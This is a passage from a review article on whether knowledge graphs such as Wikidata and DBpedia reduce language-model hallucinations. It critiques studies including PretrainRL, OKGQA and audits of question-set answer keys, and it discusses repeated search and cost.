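The loss depends only on how the right answer's probability changes relative to the wrong answer's, so a model can reduce the loss without becoming more accurate. Suppose the right answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and the wrong answer's falls from 0.40 to 0.02. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58 because the first probability has only halved while the second has shrunk twentyfold. The probability that the wrong answer lost can go to some other wrong answer. To prevent this, PretrainRL adds an ordinary next-word loss that directly raises the probability of the right answer.

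The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B's accuracy. The Wikidata set asks about things such as the location, material or colour of an entity.

| Training | PopQA | Wikidata set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| DPO only | 9.7 | 33.8 |
| Next-word loss only | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7 | 46.2 |

DPO on its own made the model worse on PopQA, as expected from the loophole. Combined with the next-word loss, it added about eight points on PopQA and nine on the Wikidata set. Larger models gained more, with Qwen3-14B rising from 19.4% to 63.4% on PopQA.

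However, Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions. They trained on PopQA's questions, repeating the whole set three times, and appear to have tested on the same ones. If so, the scores measure how well the model memorised those answers and can't show whether it became more accurate about anything else. Training also raised the share of PopQA questions for which the right answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 most likely answers, from 31.6% to 66.4%. The model must therefore have learned many answers during training, rather than only getting better at recalling what it already knew.

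A fair test would be to withhold some of the Wikidata triples from training and ask the model about them afterwards. If the method corrects the model's tendency to give famous answers, the model should at least give fewer of them to these questions, even where it can't give the right one.

The researchers tested for side effects on general abilities and reported no noticeable decline. Most changes were small, but the model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

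Gaps in Wikidata can cause harm here too. PretrainRL treats every answer other than the recorded one as wrong, but a film can have two genres or two producers, and PopQA has 1,530 questions about genre and 1,320 about producers. Liu and colleagues keep only subjects with a single recorded answer, but some of these may have a second answer that nobody has entered. If the missing answer is a common genre, it may well be among the model's top 20 answers, and the training will then teach the model to avoid a true statement.

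## Do these methods reduce false statements, and is the graph the reason?

Most of the studies so far count how many short answers match an answer key. This doesn't show how many false statements a model makes, or whether ordinary text would have helped as much as a graph. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) examines both questions. Its test, OKGQA, asks for paragraph-long answers, which are long enough for a model to state many facts and get some wrong.

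### Long answers with and without a graph

A language model wrote OKGQA's 850 questions from templates, and the researchers later extended the set to 2,050. One question is why Nixon resigned in 1974, and others call for a comparison of two leaders or an account of a scientist's work. For each question, the researchers collected all DBpedia triples within two links of the entities it mentions. These subgraphs averaged about 8,200 links. PageRank, the random-walk method that HippoRAG 2 also uses, cut them to about 150 links.

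The system then selects evidence from the smaller subgraph. It ranks entities and relations by how similar their vectors are to the question's, and gives the first *k* points, the second *k* − 1, and so on down to 1. It can pass the model the triples with the most points, or chains of triples (paths), or one connected subgraph. For paths and subgraphs, every link also has a cost:

score = sum of the points − sum of the link costs

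Suppose *k* is 3 and each link subtracts 1 point. A path from the top entity (3 points) to the third-ranked one (1 point) through the second-ranked relation (2 points) scores 3 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 5. Adding a link to an entity with no points lowers the score to 4, so the shorter path ranks higher.

FActScore and SAFE score the answers automatically. FActScore checks each fact against Wikipedia. SAFE has a language model run Google searches on each fact and decide whether the results support it. The table gives the percentage of supported facts in GPT-4o's answers.

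| Help for GPT-4o | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 54.3 | 80.1 |
| Wikipedia text | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 |

Outside evidence clearly helps, but most of the gain doesn't require a graph. Graph paths raised FActScore by 20.3 points, while Wikipedia text alone raised it by 14.1, about 70% as much. On SAFE, the best graph method gained 8.4 points and text gained 4.9, about 60% as much.

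The remaining six points on FActScore may not all come from the graph either, because the text system, IRCoT, alternates between reasoning steps and searches, while the graph versions retrieve evidence once and then answer. In this test, step-by-step reasoning lowered the unaided model's score by a point, and combining it with a comparison of several attempts lowered the score of the model with triples by a point too. IRCoT's reasoning steps may therefore have slightly lowered its score. Putting Wikipedia passages into the same prompt as the triples would have been a fairer comparison.

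Smaller models gained about as much from the graph. Llama 3.1 8B's FActScore rose from 45.1 to 65.4, higher than GPT-4o's score without help. But the researchers tested Wikipedia text only with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so we don't know how much of this gain Llama would have made with text instead.

### A judge that shares the graph's source

FActScore checks statements against Wikipedia, which is also where DBpedia gets its facts. FActScore therefore usually counts a triple copied from DBpedia as supported, even if the triple is false. A model without the graph lacks this advantage and loses points for true statements that Wikipedia omits.

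That loss seems to be large. Wikipedia supported 55% of the facts in GPT-4o's unaided answers, while Google searches supported 82%. If the answers were split into facts in the same way for both scores, about 27 facts in every 100 had support on the web but not in Wikipedia. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore come from GPT-4o replacing true statements that Wikipedia lacks with true statements that Wikipedia contains.

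Sui and colleagues could answer with their SAFE results, because SAFE isn't limited to Wikipedia. The share of unsupported facts fell from 17.5% to 12.6% with text and to 9.2% with a subgraph. The subgraph still cut the share almost in half, which is the best evidence in OKGQA that graphs reduce false statements. But SAFE isn't fully independent of Wikipedia, because it checks facts with Google, which often returns Wikipedia pages.

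They also report a correlation of 0.78 between their automatic ratings and those of three annotators, who rated 100 answers. But these ratings covered qualities such as relevance and comprehensiveness, and even the one called "correctness" measured how clearly and specifically an answer responded to the question. No annotator checked the verdicts of FActScore or SAFE. For those, the researchers compared three language models as judges and found agreement of 0.70 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the choice of judge matters little, but all three could be making the same mistakes.

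A model can also raise either percentage by stating fewer facts. *KARLA* (2026) reports this side effect in a test with YAGO, where models given all the triples one link from an entity did well on factuality but made fewer claims. Sui and colleagues give only percentages, but their ratings for comprehensiveness rose from 65.4 to 76.6 with a subgraph, which suggests that the answers didn't simply contain less. FActScore would also miss the error in any answer that merged two people with the same name.

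The choice of questions favours the graph too. The researchers started from DBpedia entities and state that DBpedia can answer every question, although their check found a complete chain of relations for only 87% of them. The subgraphs start from entities named in the questions, so the test also largely avoids entity linking. In ordinary use, gaps in the graph would reduce the gain.

The researchers classify 364 of the 850 questions as requests for a prediction or an evaluation, such as where Tesla might innovate next. FActScore and SAFE can check the factual claims in the answers to these questions, but not whether the prediction or evaluation itself is good.

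### Damaging the graph on purpose

In a variant called OKGQA-P, a program damages a chosen share of the links. It swaps the relations of two triples, replaces a relation with a wrong one, redirects a link to an unrelated entity or deletes the link. With half the links damaged, models that received triples or paths did worse on FActScore than a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Models that received subgraphs were less affected. Wrong relations did the most harm to models that received triples or paths, though these models still beat the one without a graph as long as less than 40% of the links were damaged.

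Sui and colleagues reasonably argue that a real graph such as Wikidata is very unlikely to be half wrong, since volunteers keep correcting it. But a graph could lose its advantage over text with far fewer errors. With triples, GPT-4o's score falls from 72.5 with no damage to 54.3, its score with step-by-step reasoning, at 50% damage. If scores fall in a straight line, every additional 10% of damaged links lowers the triples score by about 3.6 points. Triples would then lose their three-point lead over Wikipedia text when about 8% of the links are wrong, and paths would lose theirs at about 14%. These figures are rough and assume that the text has no errors.

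Random damage may also understate the problem, since AgentKGV's results suggest that real errors are much harder to detect than made-up ones. A model can more easily ignore a triple that gives a car company as someone's birthplace than one that gives a plausible date belonging to another person of the same name.

### What the reviews conclude

Two reviews are favourable. *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023; appeared at a conference in 2024) surveys methods from 2019 to 2023. It reports that facts from a graph improved small models' performance on question answering by more than 80%, and that success on complex questions depends heavily on the retrieval step. It describes checking answers against a graph as a way to reduce hallucinations, though one that takes more computing and may miss some errors.

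Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, chose nine papers from 103 search results. They report relative improvements of 4% to 320% on question sets, mostly with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The 320% comes from film questions that require following two links in the graph, where the score rose from about 24 to 99.1.

The review compares each system with the same language model without a graph, so it can't separate the effect of a graph from the effect of having any outside evidence. In OKGQA, that comparison would have attributed all 20 points to the graph. Wagner and colleagues also infer from the higher scores that hallucinations became less likely, but most of the papers measured only whether answers were right. Li and colleagues are more cautious in their survey of hallucination. They expect graphs to help but find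 that graphs bring problems similar to those of ordinary RAG.

### Why a higher score can hide more false answers

Exact match gives zero to a false answer and zero to "I don't know". A system can therefore score higher while telling users more falsehoods, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the graph | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
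| With the graph | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% |

The graph makes the model more willing to answer, so it gets ten more questions right and fifteen more wrong. A score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer would fall from 30 to 25. A checker that turns wrong answers into refusals can raise this score without changing exact match.

Sui and colleagues add that accuracy can't show why an answer is wrong. The system may have retrieved the wrong triple and the model repeated it, or the system may have retrieved the right triple and the model didn't use it.

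Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, measured how much requiring an exact wording match can affect scores. GPT-4o scored 45.3% by exact match and 54.2% when another model could accept equivalent answers. That difference of about nine points is larger than many of the gains that researchers credit to a graph.

### Errors in the answer keys

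The answer keys often contain errors. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 popular question sets and judged 57% correct on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Question set | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |
| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 99% |

The samples are small, so the WebQSP figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 on graph-based systems used WebQSP, CWQ or both.

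Some of the errors are plain mistakes, such as the answer key giving 2005 for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are outdated answers, such as naming Ollanta Humala, who held office from 2011 to 2016, as the current president of Peru. Another question asks what George Wilson does for a living without indicating which George Wilson, and one asks what to do in Atlanta today with children.

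A model that gives one of the answers listed in a WebQSP key gets its point even if the key leaves out other valid answers. The audit counts such incomplete keys as inaccurate, so its result doesn't mean that half of all WebQSP scores are wrong. Getting points despite incomplete keys may partly explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored around 80% on WebQSP without a graph in El Khatib and Difallah's tests.

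Outdated answer keys bias the scores in favour of the graph. Many of these test sets take their answers from Freebase, which closed in 2016. A system that looks up Peru's president in Freebase finds the same outdated name as the key and is marked right, while a model that names the current president is marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 keys are out of date. A system that copies the right entry from the old graph 80% of the time scores 80, but only 64 of its answers are true today. A model that gives the current answer 80% of the time has 80 true answers but scores 64.

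A high score on MetaQA does not show that a system's answers are true. The 99.1 in Wagner and colleagues' review comes from this set, but Zhang and colleagues judged only 20% of their MetaQA sample correct (another part of their paper gives 25%). A system that matches nearly every answer in the key is reproducing a film database, including its errors.

Almost all of FreeBaseQA's reference answers are correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without a graph, which leaves little room for a graph to improve accuracy.

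### A cleaner question set

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement question set from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 gathers a subgraph around an entity, writes a question that takes at least two links to answer, and writes a database query for it. A program runs the query and keeps the question only if the result matches the model's answer. The set has 10,787 questions, and the researchers judged 289 of a sample of 300 to be correct.

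The next table gives accuracy on 1,079 test questions, counting equivalent answers as right. In ToG and PoG, GPT-4o explores the graph step by step.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o with ToG | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o with PoG | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o with exactly the right triples | 84.9% |

PoG, the best graph system, gained six points, about twice the gain from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gained 31 points when the prompt contained the right triples, so PoG achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, although the graph contained the answer to every question. Finding the right triples is the main difficulty, as it was in KGR's error analysis. Even with the right triples, GPT-4o failed on 15% of the questions.

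Graph-constrained reasoning had a hit rate of 93% on WebQSP but scored 62.8% here on a similar measure, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o alone. These questions are harder as well as cleaner, so the drop isn't all due to better answer keys. The test also has no version that supplies text instead of the graph, and its questions come from Wikidata, so the gain over GPT-4o alone probably overstates how much the graph helps.

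### Eighty questions with Wikidata

A smaller study, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, measured hallucination more directly. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tools for Wikidata. For each name in a question, the model must search for matching entities, pick one and fetch its properties. To find the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, for example, it would look up his birthplace, then the country, then its capital. If the properties aren't enough, the model can write its own database query or read the first 8,000 words of the entity's Wikipedia article.

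The researchers had an AI write 80 questions, corrected them by hand and wrote reference answers, mainly from Wikipedia. Three automatic judges compared the model's answers with the reference answers. The table shows how many of the 80 answers each judge rated as factual.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 31 | 62 |
| AIMon | 26 | 48 |
| Language model with a rubric | 31 | 60 |

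The improvement is too large to be due to chance. According to Vectara, 34 answers were factual only when the model had the tools, and 3 only when it didn't. However, the model could read Wikipedia, the source of most of the reference answers, and no version of the system had Wikipedia without Wikidata. The study is good evidence that looking things up reduces false answers, but it can't show how much Wikidata contributed. In OKGQA, which tested text as a separate condition, the text accounted for most of the gain.

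The evidence the tools returned also didn't always support the answers. A fourth judge compared 79 answers with that evidence and found support for 54, or 68%. Five of the other 25 passed all three earlier judges, so the model may have answered those from memory. The remaining 20 failed at least one.

Some apparent errors came from the reference answers. For questions about historical figures, the model sometimes gave a country or capital that was right at the time, while the reference gave the modern one. Alsayyed and colleagues call their results exploratory because the set is so small.

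### When the model can search more than once

The case for a graph over text is strongest for questions that combine several facts, such as the one about Erik Hort's birthplace, where an ordinary vector search missed the article on Montebello. But a model that can search twice can answer such a question without a graph, by first finding that Hort was born in Montebello and then searching for Montebello.

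*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how far repeated searching can replace a graph. It compared plain vector search with five systems, including HippoRAG 2, that first organise the same text into a graph or a similar structure. All used the same language model and retrieval limits. In one setting, the model got a single set of passages, while in another it could reason, search and read the results repeatedly until it was ready to answer. The researchers also trained some models by reinforcement learning to decide when to search and what for.

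Repeated searching greatly improved plain vector search and narrowed its gap to the graph systems, especially after training. The graphs kept an advantage on complex, multi-step questions, and the models' searches were more stable with them. Earlier studies measured the benefit of a graph with a single search, so their results probably overstate the benefit for a model that can search again.

This comparison of graphs with text is well controlled, but it covers only graphs that a program builds from the text itself. Such a graph makes passages easier to find but adds no facts from elsewhere. Wikidata, by contrast, could add facts or help a system catch an error in a web page. Another limitation is that the benchmark scores answers to questions, not false statements.

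Web search doesn't always help either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which four models estimated quantities, such as health statistics, with and without web search. Search gave the better estimate in only 40% of comparisons. With search, Claude Sonnet's typical error more than doubled. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but the sample was too small to be sure of that improvement. The results suggest that search disrupts models that already know a subject well. The test didn't use a graph, but triples could have the same effect, as they sometimes did for GPT-4.1-mini on FactKG.

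### Wikidata as a tool for current models

Connecting a model to Wikidata is now fairly easy. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (2026) mentions a server, maintained by the Wikidata community, that lets models run database queries and search for entities and properties by meaning. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools.

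Using the graph well is harder. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that hide the names a model would normally look up. They might start with the race held at the Circuit de Monaco during the 1986 Formula One season, then replace the circuit's name with "a street circuit for auto racing". A program checks that the description still fits only one race and that, without any one of the new clues, it would also fit another. It can repeat this up to ten times.

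Two models used the same 13 functions to explore a copy of Wikidata from February 2026. With direct calls, everything a function returns goes into the model's conversation, which can mean thousands of facts for a well-connected entity. In the other setup, the model writes Python code to store the results and reads only the parts it needs. Half of the 100 questions were about a single entity, and the other half required following several links.

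| Model and setup | Single entity, out of 50 | Several links, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, direct calls | 40 | 9 |
| gpt-6-luna, Python | 42 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct calls | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Python | 46 | 28 |

Better handling of the results helped both models, mostly on the harder questions. With so few questions, some of the difference could be chance, and some could come from the different numbers of calls to the graph that the two setups allowed. Access to a graph that contains the answers is not enough, since even in the better setup gpt-6-luna missed 31 of the 50 questions that needed several links, all of which Wikidata can answer.

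Chenene and colleagues compared two ways of using Wikidata, so their test doesn't measure how the models would have scored without it, from memory or with a web search. The test questions also came from Wikidata.

*KARLA* describes a related problem with older ways of using tools, in which the prompt merely tells the model that it can query a graph. The model can partly manage short questions, but in a long answer it tends to make one query and then rely on memory. KARLA trains the model to query the graph as it writes and inserts the graph's answers directly into the text. This method did better on both PopQA and FActScore than giving the model nearby triples.

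El Khatib and Difallah found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about eight points with a complete graph. This result comes closest to showing that a graph still helps newer models, but neither model could search the web in that comparison, and the questions and answers came from Freebase.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests models with web search, but no model in that test is given a knowledge graph. The test uses questions about little-known entities and questions with several steps, because models are less likely to know the answers already. The paper notes that no question is certain to require a search, since training data differs between models.

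None of these studies compares how many false statements a current model makes using web search with and without Wikidata. They therefore don't show whether a general graph still reduces errors for such a model. The results with repeated search suggest that the benefit is smaller than older studies report and probably concentrated in questions that combine many facts.

### Cost and delay

Using a program to build a graph from text is expensive before anyone asks a question. Fan and colleagues list the expenses of extracting the entities, summarising the text, constructing the graph and maintaining the index. They find that the expense makes sense when it is spread over many questions. If a company spent $1,000 on building a graph, that would be 10 cents per question over 10,000 questions and a hundredth of a cent over 10 million. If the collection changed every day, the cost of each update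 would be spread over fewer questions.

Wikidata and DBpedia already exist, so the main expense is in using them. Wagner and colleagues note that graph systems make several model calls before they answer, which takes more time and money. Systems that explore the graph one link at a time are the most demanding, because the model may have to compare hundreds of relations at each step. Wagner and colleagues rank the costs but do not measure them. TruthfulRAG, one graph system, takes 35 to 45 seconds per question.

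The delay depends on whether the calls can run at the same time. A checker that takes three seconds per claim can check 20 claims in about three seconds if it runs them in parallel, although it still has to run all 20 checks. A model that follows five links needs each result before it can choose the next step, so at three seconds per step it takes 15 seconds. The questions where a graph has the clearest advantage over text often require following several links, which makes them the slowest to answer with a graph.
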